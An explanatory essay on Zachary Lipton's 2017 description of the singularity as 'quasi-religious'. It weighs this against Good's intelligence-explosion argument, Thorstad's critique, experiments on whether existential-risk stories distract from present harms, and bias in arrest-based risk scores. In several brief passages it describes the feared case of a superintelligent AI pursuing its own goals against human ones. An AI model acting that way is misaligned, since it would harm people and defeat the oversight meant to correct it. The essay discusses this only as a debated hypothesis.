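# Zachary Lipton's criticism of singularity and AI existential-risk narratives

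## Who is Zachary Lipton, and why did he call the singularity "quasi-religious"?

Zachary Chase Lipton is a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and chief technology officer of Abridge, a company whose software turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. In machine learning, engineers fit a system's behaviour to data instead of programming it by hand. Lipton earned a first degree in economics and mathematics at Columbia University in 2007 and a doctorate in computer science at the University of California San Diego in 2017, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Chase Lipton*. Before moving into machine learning, he spent several years as a jazz saxophonist, as Thomas (2023) describes in *Reliable deep learning in dynamic environments*. He also founded a blog, Approximately Correct, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Lipton*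 still lists among his work.

In March 2017, when he had nearly finished his doctorate and had a post waiting at Carnegie Mellon, he published *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* on that blog. Most of it concerns journalism, but in one sentence he calls the Singularity "a quasi-religious event with no reliable definition or connection to science" and says the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized it. Whether the charge is fair depends a good deal on which singularity he meant, because several ideas share the name.

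### What people meant by "the singularity"

In the loosest sense, the singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too great to foresee. The word comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it approaches infinity, and that the function here is the rate of progress.

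Kurzweil bases his version on trends in quantities such as the computing power a dollar buys. He finds that these have grown at least exponentially for decades, and he extends the curves to predict dates. He has said repeatedly that by 2029 an AI will be able to do anything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

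The British mathematician I. J. Good made a different argument in the 1960s, one that doesn't rely on charts. Thorstad quotes it in full in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later turned the argument into a warning. They worry about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because people might be in the way of some other goal. They regard this as an existential risk, meaning a risk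 of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

Yudkowsky himself complained about this muddle, and in 2007 he sorted talk of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil's curves), the event horizon (the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea that nobody can predict a world containing minds smarter than ours) and the intelligence explosion. Any one of these could be wrong without the others being wrong. A later forum post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, judged that the accelerating-change and event-horizon schools had held up best and that the intelligence explosion had proved "interestingly wrong", though that verdict is open to dispute.

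### Musk's warnings

The public heard most of this from Elon Musk. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October, at MIT, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and called it probably our biggest existential threat. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that December he helped found OpenAI. In July 2017, a few months after Lipton's post, he told American state governors that AI endangered civilisation and that they should regulate it early.

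Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates also voiced their concern publicly. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes how the usual dismissal of such concerns changed. At first people said that only cranks on the internet believed such things. Once famous people believed them, the reply became that no real expert in the field did. Lipton wrote as an expert in the field, or very nearly one, and his impatience with celebrities who make pronouncements about AI belongs to this second phase.

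Musk's warnings were closer to Bostrom's thinking than to Kurzweil's. He was not extrapolating from technological trends, as Kurzweil did, and he was certainly not looking forward to the singularity Kurzweil predicted for 2045. A criticism that applies only to Kurzweil therefore leaves Musk's warnings, which were better known in 2017, largely unanswered.

### The post of March 2017

Lipton begins his diagnosis in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* with the high demand for information about machine learning and the short supply of people to explain it. Google searches for the subject had risen nearly fivefold in five years, and graduate courses in it at San Diego had enrolled more than 300 students. As a young doctoral student, he had written for the data-science site KDnuggets, where, in his experience, articles about deep learning drew about ten times as many readers as other stories. Few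 of these readers had a concrete sense of what was going on, few academics could or would explain it to them, and few journalists knew enough to try. He wrote that "charlatans" filled the gap.

Investors' money also supported the demand. InfoQ's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017), which covered the post for software developers that April, included a remark by the investor Andy Stewart of Motive Partners that the valuation of anything with machine learning or blockchain in it was rising twofold to fivefold.

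Lipton gave a few signs that something had gone wrong. Companies that should have known better, IBM among them, circulated lists of "AI influencers" who had mostly contributed nothing to AI. Educated people, on hearing what he did for a living, asked him about the Singularity "with startling regularity". And the quality of reporting had not improved as the volume grew. He admitted that the press also made a cartoon of string theory, but string theory was not about to affect anyone's job or freedom of speech. Machine learning might, and he doubted that a public without a clear picture of it could regulate it sensibly. (The damage done by the systems themselves, such as unemployment and unfair automated decisions, he expressly set aside in this post.)

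Lipton's example of bad journalism was Maureen Dowd's *Vanity Fair* article on the AI apocalypse, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. When a reader named David commented that the article had seemed pretty good to him, Lipton wondered whether he was joking, then listed his objections. He said Dowd had made developments in AI look like the product of two men's personalities, had not distinguished scientific results from religious prophecy, and had told readers nothing about what machine learning does or how it might affect them. David replied that he wasn't joking, and that explaining such effects was never the point of the article. He seems right about that, since a profile of Musk doesn't have to teach machine learning. The complaint about mixing results with prophecy is more serious, but Lipton cited no passage that readers could check.

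He presented the post as an introduction to four others. The first would cover the influencer industry. Another, "The Prophets (Profits?) of Futurism", would critique the Singularity and ancestor simulations, the idea that we live inside a computer model run by our descendants. He already called many such ideas "inconcrete and unfalsifiable" and said they had a flavour of mysticism. A third would collect typical failures of the press, such as confusing real technology with fiction and exaggerating how closely neural networks resemble brains. The last would explain how misinformation affects voters and politicians.

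On 31 March 2017, Lipton published notes on the response to the post. In April the blog ran a spoof, *DeepMind Solves AGI, Summons Demon*, in which Dr Fälschung Wissenschaftler (roughly "Dr Forgery Scientist") stumbles on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by cutting doughnut-shaped holes in a neural network. A fictional Musk announces that the demon has arrived, and a fictional Kurzweil admits that he had expected progress to be doubly exponential but never triply so. Another post that month, on a *Guardian* film about a Japanese android named Erica, concerns press failure. The critical essay on futurism does not seem to have appeared. In 2017, then, Lipton's charge that the singularity has no definition and no science behind it rests on a few phrases, the spoof and what he wrote in the comments.

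### What readers objected to

Several of the comments find real weaknesses. One reader thought Lipton was exaggerating the problem, arguing that journalists already distinguished narrow AI from general AI, that general AI was an existential threat, and that nobody, including Lipton, knew how far off it was. Lipton replied that misinformation far outweighed good coverage. He named some writers he admired, including Jack Clark, who had by then left Bloomberg for OpenAI, and compared the situation to the press's failure to explain the derivatives market before the financial crash. Another reader correctly observed that he had offered no numbers, which he should have done if he was going to use the word "epidemic". Others pointed out that reporters get law, medicine and economics wrong about as often.

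A veteran of earlier AI research told the younger generation to stop whining, since academics had spent decades promising machines they could not deliver. Elsewhere in the thread, Lipton partly agreed, saying that researchers who would never use such grand language in a paper go on to found start-ups with names like "BrainMind". But he denied that he was defending his colleagues, who he said were benefiting from the hype. He said it misled the public, who were now living with algorithms that chose their news.

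The most telling objection concerned the confusion described above. A reader who disliked Kurzweil's singularity said that critics never engaged with Yudkowsky's, and instead conflated the two and laughed at "the dumbest nearby stereotype". The reader quoted an old passage in which Yudkowsky mocked people who read a second-hand account of the singularity and conclude that it is "geek religion". Yudkowsky had anticipated Lipton's phrase by about ten years. Nothing in the post answers this objection. Lipton named only Kurzweil and did not mention Good's argument about machines designing machines.

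### The comparison with religion

Lipton was not the first to compare belief in the singularity to religion, and others had explained the comparison more fully. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) considered why people believe in important things that nobody has seen. Some people rely on rational argument or observation, while fideists believe by faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord found no good evidence of either kind for the singularity, so they classed its believers as fideists. They added that even religious thinkers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz considered fideism wishful thinking. Defenders of the singularity could answer this criticism with good arguments or observations.

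Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traced the belief that computers will become transcendently intelligent, and that people will upload their minds into them, to the apocalyptic tradition in Judaism and Christianity. If he is right, this origin explains why the idea appeals to so many people, but it doesn't make the idea false, just as a religious motive for studying the heavens didn't make an astronomer's measurements wrong. *Future of AI 5* (2016), from the blog of the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, accepted that anyone is free to have faith in the singularity but expressed concern about people so preoccupied with the afterlife that they neglect their ordinary duties.

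Lipton's phrase has a little of all of these in it, but its definite claims are his two complaints, about definition and science. He was drawn into an argument over both.

### "Technology is not a quantity"

A reader objected that the singularity had a good basis because technological capability was growing at a "double exponential" rate. Lipton asked what precisely was doubly exponential, since "*Technology* is not a quantity". He added that supporting such a claim with a link to Kurzweil's own website had a religious flavour.

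The reader came back with a formula:

W = W₀ · exp(C₁ · exp(C₂ · t))

Here t is time, W₀, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and W is proportional to a particular capability, such as the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. The percentage by which W grows each year itself rises exponentially, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it stays the same.

That answered Lipton's question, and the argument moved on to whether the curve would last and what it would prove. Other readers noted that the data table stopped in 1998 and that single-thread processor speed had since stalled. One said that jet engines and rockets had also improved quickly until they reached physical limits. The curve's defender quoted Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that three-dimensional molecular computing would take over when the current way of making chips reached its limits, around 2020. Another sceptic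 thought all this was beside the point, because even an infinitely fast processor would hardly help people who do not know what to compute. Someone replied that infinite speed would let people solve many problems by brute force.

The formula gives an enormous but finite value of W for a distant date, so Kurzweil's curve does not seem to contain a singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a point at which the function breaks down. To get a singularity, one must add Good's claim about what machines will do with the computing power. Lipton's short retort also seems to have identified a weakness in the argument. Calculations per dollar can be measured, but the argument depends on intelligence, and nobody in the thread said how to measure that.

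The charge of unfalsifiability is weaker. The sceptic who wanted a roadmap of coming advances, and who called belief without one quasi-religious, got the fair reply that knowing facts about the future would be clairvoyance. A prediction is falsifiable if some outcome would count against it, and the prediction that a machine will be able to do whatever a person can by 2029 meets that test. Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, though some independent estimates, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, were much lower. The predicted billionfold increase in "effective intelligence" by 2045 cannot be tested this way because it has no unit, so Lipton's term "quasi-religious" fits it.

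### What a full argument looks like

The philosopher David Thorstad is as sceptical as Lipton, and his paper gives some idea of what the missing essay on futurism would have needed. He begins with the definition that Lipton said did not exist. Adapting earlier work by Ammon Eden and colleagues, he defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that growth in a specified quantity will accelerate and cause a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines, that quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves.

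He then grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, though other sceptics dispute both points. He objects to the assumed rate of growth. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would still take twenty years. An explosion needs faster growth, and most models use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

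Growth like that has to continue for a long time, too. David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends the hypothesis, has in mind a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad's cautionary example is world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that, under a well-known model published in 1960, it would become infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

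Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth in machine intelligence to slow, chiefly that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research also fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry sustained Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, only by adding more people and money. Bostrom had treated that record as the product of roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort was growing throughout.

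This is a much better case than anything in the 2017 post, but it is incomplete. Falling productivity means that each unit of research yields less progress. As Thorstad acknowledges in a note, it doesn't determine how much research will be done, and Good's central claim is that machines will do the research. If they can add researchers faster than ideas become scarce, growth need not slow. Thorstad argues that defenders have to show this and have not, which leaves the hypothesis improbable but does not refute it.

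His account also makes "no connection to science" hard to accept as it stands. He lists Good, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, all important figures in the history of AI, among the hypothesis's defenders, and says that a nontrivial minority of current AI researchers endorse it. In a 2016 survey that he cites, the median researcher gave even odds of human-level AI within forty years. Human-level AI falls well short of a singularity, so the survey does not support Kurzweil. But it does suggest that the divide between science and prophecy did not neatly separate Lipton's fellow researchers from futurists.

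### Misinformation among the sceptics

Lipton wrote as though misinformation about AI came from enthusiasts and alarmists. A year later, in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute took his clearest example of it from a sceptic. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build AGI, and that the concept was "barely coherent". Pinker was plainly wrong about the projects. A survey had counted 45 of them, DeepMind and OpenAI openly described themselves as working on AGI, and there was a project at Harvard, Pinker's own university. Baum is less convincing on coherence, since his evidence is that the field has a journal and a professional society, which many muddled fields also have.

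Baum agrees with Lipton in part, and also blames science fiction, casual remarks by celebrities and the low profile of careful scholarship. But he thinks people on every side have reasons to believe what suits them. AI researchers remember the "AI winters", when inflated promises led to disappointment and lost funding, and may dismiss superintelligence to protect their field. Others have built their careers on the prospect. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, says on his website that his main goal since the age of about fifteen has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. Baum is not neutral either, since his own institute studies catastrophic risks.

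Baum also suggests that most AI researchers are like television weather forecasters, a comparison that bears directly on Lipton's standing. Forecasters know a great deal about the atmosphere, and viewers ask them about global warming, yet as a group they have been more doubtful about it than most other earth scientists. Forecasting tomorrow's weather is a different skill from understanding the climate. Similarly, most AI researchers build narrow systems, but reporters ask them about general ones. The comparison assumes that there is a body of knowledge about superintelligence, as there is about climate, and that most AI researchers lack it. Lipton would have denied that such knowledge exists, and in 2018 Baum himself reported rather little expert consensus, even on whether superintelligence was possible.

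Baum's definition of misinformation is also too broad to be much help to a reader deciding whom to believe. It covers any claim that later turns out false, so in every open dispute one side must be spreading misinformation, though no one yet knows which. His practical advice is more useful. He reviews research on correcting mistaken beliefs in science teaching, where the method with the best record is a detailed text that explains what is wrong, what is right, and why. Lipton had promised his readers something like that about the Singularity.

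## Do warnings about AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

One reader of *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* responded to Lipton's comparison with the derivatives market by asking what damage misinformation about AI did. Lipton replied that people were worrying about the wrong problems, such as sentient AI, and were oblivious to the concrete ones. He listed discrimination by algorithms that make decisions about people, unemployment caused by technology, and "mindless recommender systems that optimize only clicks", giving fake news on Facebook as an example of the last.

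This is an early version of the distraction argument, the claim that attention to speculative AI catastrophe reduces attention to harms AI causes now. The argument became common in 2023, when two much-publicised open letters warned of existential risk. That June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, acknowledges that the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street by then.

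Later versions of the distraction argument often accuse people of raising the alarm to protect a business, which Lipton's milder reply did not do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists four supposed effects as the argument's first premise: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

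### The steps of the argument

Lipton's version of the distraction argument depends on three claims: that people and institutions have limited attention, that stories of catastrophe take attention that would otherwise go to present harms, and that policy on those harms is worse as a result. The third claim rests on his premise that voters and politicians can't sensibly regulate what they don't understand.

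Attention is limited, but articles about AI catastrophe don't necessarily draw it away from present harms. Someone who reads about killer robots might otherwise have read about football, not discrimination by algorithms, and the article might even make them curious about what else AI does. Public attention is also only loosely linked to policy, since courts and specialist agencies deal with many subjects that the public barely follows. Lipton's own comparison with financial derivatives shows that the public can be uninformed without being distracted, because the press failed to explain derivatives even though no science-fiction stories about them were competing for space.

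His choice of "sentient AI" as the wrong problem also mixes two complaints. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would also say that a public preoccupied with sentience had misunderstood, because their warnings do not depend on machines having feelings. One of Lipton's three concrete problems was itself partly a forecast, since self-driving vehicles had not put millions of drivers out of work in 2017, though several of his readers expected them to.

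### Arrests and offences

Lipton explained the first of his three harms most fully in *The Uses and Ethics of AI*, a Compass Datacenters interview recorded in February 2021. Some American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A statistical model calculates it from facts such as the defendant's job, postcode and previous offences. The people who build the model want to predict who will offend, but they only have records of who gets arrested, so they use those instead. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will look more dangerous even when they behave no differently.

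Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and 200 people in each group reoffend. Suppose also that police arrest 60 percent of the reoffenders in group A and 30 percent of those in group B.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 200 | 200 |
| Share of reoffenders arrested | 60% | 30% |
| Cases in the data | 120 | 60 |
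| Risk the model learns | 12% | 6% |
| True risk | 20% | 20% |

A model that fits these data perfectly will rate group A as twice as risky as group B, even if it isn't given each defendant's group, as long as postcode is a good indicator of it. The usual test won't reveal the mistake, because the test data also consist of arrests, and the figures of 12 and 6 percent match the arrest rates exactly. Collecting more data of the same kind would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the mistake.

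The problem can also reinforce itself. On a panel in December 2020, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Los límites técnicos de la ética de la IA* (2020), Lipton pointed out that a prediction alone is not enough to decide what to do. If a police force sends officers wherever a model predicts crime, they will find more crime there, and their arrests will go into the next dataset. He made the same point about his third harm, the recommender system. A film service can learn which of the films it displayed people clicked on, but that doesn't make it sensible to recommend whatever they are most likely to click on. The data also already reflect the old system's choices about which films to show.

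Lipton and his colleagues also studied real arrests, and the results complicate his example. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) used police records of nearly 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police arrested 56 percent of the White offenders and 42 percent of the Black offenders. The gap was widest for robbery and aggravated assault and small for murder and rape.

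Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 89 percent of recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, and only 26 percent of those assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57 percent of offenders were Black, and the arrest rate was 54 percent. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. So a model trained on arrests for violence could understate Black defendants' risk relative to White defendants', the opposite of what Lipton's example suggests. For drug and traffic offences, however, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Arrests are a poor substitute for offences in both cases, but correcting the scores requires knowing which crimes and which police force the data describe.

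This harm is real, and the public heard about it even though it is technical and easy to miss. In May 2016, ten months before Lipton's post, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in Broward County, Florida. It reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than White ones. Critics disputed its measure of bias, and the dispute prompted much research on fairness in machine learning. Journalists had brought one of the problems Lipton considered neglected to researchers' attention while Musk's warnings were already in the news.

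### Three experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that catastrophe stories crowd out concern for present harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024: one with 3,000 Americans, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one with 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts on a single topic, which was either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

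In the first study, participants then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question conflated likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study.

As expected, headlines about existential risk raised AI's perceived capability of causing such harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table gives the estimated changes. Researchers usually treat a result as more than chance if its adjusted P value is below 0.05. The adjustment matters here because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

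| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these changes passes the threshold, and it counts against the distraction argument, since people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm. The largest change in the table, a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact, comes very close to the threshold but did not recur in the third study, which had more participants. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would be a fair summary, and Hoes and Gilardi say roughly that in the body of their article, though their title is more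 definite. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as having disproved the distraction claim.

In every group of the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them. These ratings don't fit Lipton's 2017 description of a public oblivious to present problems, though that description may have been fair at the time. By 2024, people had lived with ChatGPT for more than a year and seen a great deal of news about it, so an experiment on them can't show what an earlier public would have thought.

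The method is also limited because respondents can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas legislators with limited time have to choose which to address. The researchers did ask for rankings in the first two studies, which come closer to a forced choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of coverage. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes stated the conclusion carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

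### Press space, legislation and money

Newspapers have limited space, so they are a better place to look for signs that warnings about catastrophe crowd out present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles that reported some negative effect of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the open letters of 2023. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles, discrimination and bias in 13 percent, and economic risks, including job losses, in about 25 percent.

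These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the articles, and the researchers found that it had put about 15 percent of a sample in a plainly wrong category. A count of articles also gives a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. Still, existential risk could have dominated the coverage only if it was badly undercounted. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that the press emphasizes tangible social harms more than research papers on AI risk do. Lipton's complaint that the press neglected such harms does not fit the coverage of these years, whatever its merits in 2017.

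The best recent count for legislation comes from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They analysed 684 proposed and enacted American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, recording which risks each document mentioned and whether it set out measures against them in any detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
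|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Discrimination gets more than twice as many mentions in federal documents as AI that pursues its own goals, the danger Bostrom and Yudkowsky have in mind. Dangerous capabilities get more than either. Lipton was right to worry about employment, which gets very few mentions, but it is hard to blame stories of machine takeover for that when takeover gets about as few. If any subject is using up the time of people who write about AI for the federal government, it is more likely to be security, which gets far more mentions. The count leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, which matters for discrimination in particular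 because much of the law against it is general.

A count cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues instead offer a few cases. President Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and job displacement. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit did concentrate on existential risk, but they think this was natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit discusses warming and leaves local air pollution to others. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they have a stake in the question. They concede that some distraction is possible.

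The evidence on funding is older. In August 2023, a few months after the open letters, the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased algorithms. Ford's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so a change of priorities in 2023 might not have shown up until later.

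Campaigners have found that talk of extinction doesn't hold the public's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and they want campaigners to talk about the kind of harm Lipton wanted discussed because those messages work better.

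### AI ethics and AI safety

A quarrel between two groups of researchers lies behind the argument about attention. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) describes it in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. AI ethics researchers mostly study present systems and problems such as bias, misinformation, privacy and energy use, while AI safety researchers mostly study what happens if AI becomes powerful enough to compete with humanity for control. Häggström says openly that he sympathizes more with the safety researchers.

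He describes two ways that attention to AI safety could affect AI ethics. If the supply of attention and money for AI's consequences is fixed, whatever AI safety gains, AI ethics must lose. But the success of AI safety may also persuade people that AI's consequences matter, and some of the new attention may spill over to AI ethics. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. He cites two preliminary studies from 2023. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially after that spring's publicity about extinction. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support action on AI ethics. He acknowledges that neither settles the question. Interest in all AI topics was rising that year, and AI ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

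Häggström found that the demands for silence came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, while safety researchers mostly resented being told to stop. He had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. He thinks the quarrel depends on whether existential risk is real. If it is a ghost story, as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called it, society should spend the money elsewhere, but if it is real, telling people to stop discussing it is dangerous, even if they draw some attention away from other things. This seems right, and it means that the distraction argument is weak on its own. People who use it have usually already decided that the catastrophe won't happen. Lipton certainly had, since he thought the singularity had no connection to science.

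Häggström is less persuasive when he tries to explain why AI ethicists dismiss existential risk. He claims that they rarely give good reasons, and then looks for other explanations, such as their politics or a habit of joking about the *Terminator* films. His main example of their weak reasoning is a debate in which he argued the other side.

He ends by asking the two sides to unite against those who want to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued in December 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it have the same problem, because the leading companies do not know how to control their systems. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that rules on current harms may also reduce existential risk.

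Lipton's own examples suggest a link between present harms and existential risk. A risk score that predicts arrests when the court wanted to predict offences, or a recommender that maximises clicks when people wanted something worth watching, meets the target it was given but not the one its makers intended. The usual case for existential risk starts from the same difficulty, that nobody knows how to specify exactly what they want from a machine, and adds the assumption that the machine is far more capable than people. A rule requiring companies to test for such failures before release, and to let outsiders check the results, would be useful to people worried about either kind of harm. Some other measures may help only with present harms. Better records of who commits crimes would improve a court's risk scores but do nothing about superintelligence, and Swoboda and colleagues note that removing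 biased text from training data might help with present harms but could be useless against existential ones.

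## Was he right about what machine-learning systems can do?

Lipton was impatient with prophecies about AI and also had a definite view of the technology itself, which he stated most plainly in an interview with Nikhila Natarajan of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The interview probably dates from autumn 2018, because it discusses a paper he had published that July, and Natarajan (2018) interviewed the roboticist Chelsea Finn for the same series in November. Natarajan published a summary of her conversation with Lipton, so some of the wording may be hers.

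Lipton complained that people talked about utopia or doomsday and hardly ever about what the technology was. He said researchers had become very good at "function fitting", which means using many examples to find a rule that maps inputs to outputs.

### From a straight line to a photograph

Lipton started with an example from school science, in which a pupil measures temperature and pressure several times, plots the results and looks for the line that fits them best. The line is a function, pressure = a × temperature + b, and fitting it means choosing a and b to make the gaps between the line and the measurements as small as possible overall.

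A colour photograph 200 pixels wide and 200 pixels high has 40,000 pixels. Each has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 120,000 numbers, and the output is a label such as the name of a celebrity. Nobody can draw that on graph paper, but the procedure is much the same. Engineers choose a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, written θ, and collect photographs x₁, x₂ and so on, whose correct labels y₁, y₂ and so on they already know. A computer then adjusts θ to reduce the total

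loss(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + loss(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + …

where "loss" is a measure of how wrong each answer is. Translation works the same way if someone supplies, in Lipton's example, ten million English sentences with a Hindi sentence to match each one. He found this exciting, because it gives computers abilities that programmers do not know how to write down as rules. His objection was to people who assumed that function fitting could do everything.

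### Predicting and intervening

Lipton's main example of something outside function fitting was causal reasoning. Articles were predicting that your next boss would be an AI. He accepted this for specialised pattern-recognition tasks, but said machines could not work out how the world would react to a new policy, which a boss or a government also has to do.

An invented school shows the difficulty. The school mostly tutors pupils who are struggling, and tutoring adds 5 points to anyone's score.

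| Invented example | Tutored pupils | Their average score | Untutored pupils | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 80 | 55 | 20 | 50 |
| Others | 20 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| All | 100 | 59 | 100 | 66 |

A model whose only input is whether a pupil had tutoring will learn to predict 59 for tutored pupils and 66 for the rest. Those predictions are good, but a head teacher who read them as advice would cancel the tutoring, and the school's average would fall from 62.5 to 60. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the expected score of pupils who happen to have tutoring, E(score | tutored) = 59, from the expected score if the school tutored everybody, E(score | do(tutored)) = 65.

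So Lipton identified a real problem, and even an accurate model can have it. But the problem comes more from the data than from the fitting. If the school had chosen pupils for tutoring by lottery, the same procedure would have found the 5 points. A model that also had data on who was struggling could find them too, if there was good reason to think nothing else affected the choice. A human statistician with only the bottom row of the table couldn't find them any more than the model could.

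Lipton also mentioned a rainbow-coloured dog, which people recognise as a dog because they know how the world works. The example is really about unfamiliar inputs, and it is out of date, since image models now recognise such dogs and draw them on request.

### "Reading comprehension" and other names

Lipton's most careful writing on exaggeration is the July paper, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018). It criticised four habits in their own field: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which of several changes had improved a result, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. Lipton and Steinhardt took examples from their own papers and those of established researchers, but not from those of junior researchers. Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford University, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a well-known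 research agenda on preventing accidents with AI, so a researcher could evidently share Lipton's complaints about language without sharing his view of AI risk.

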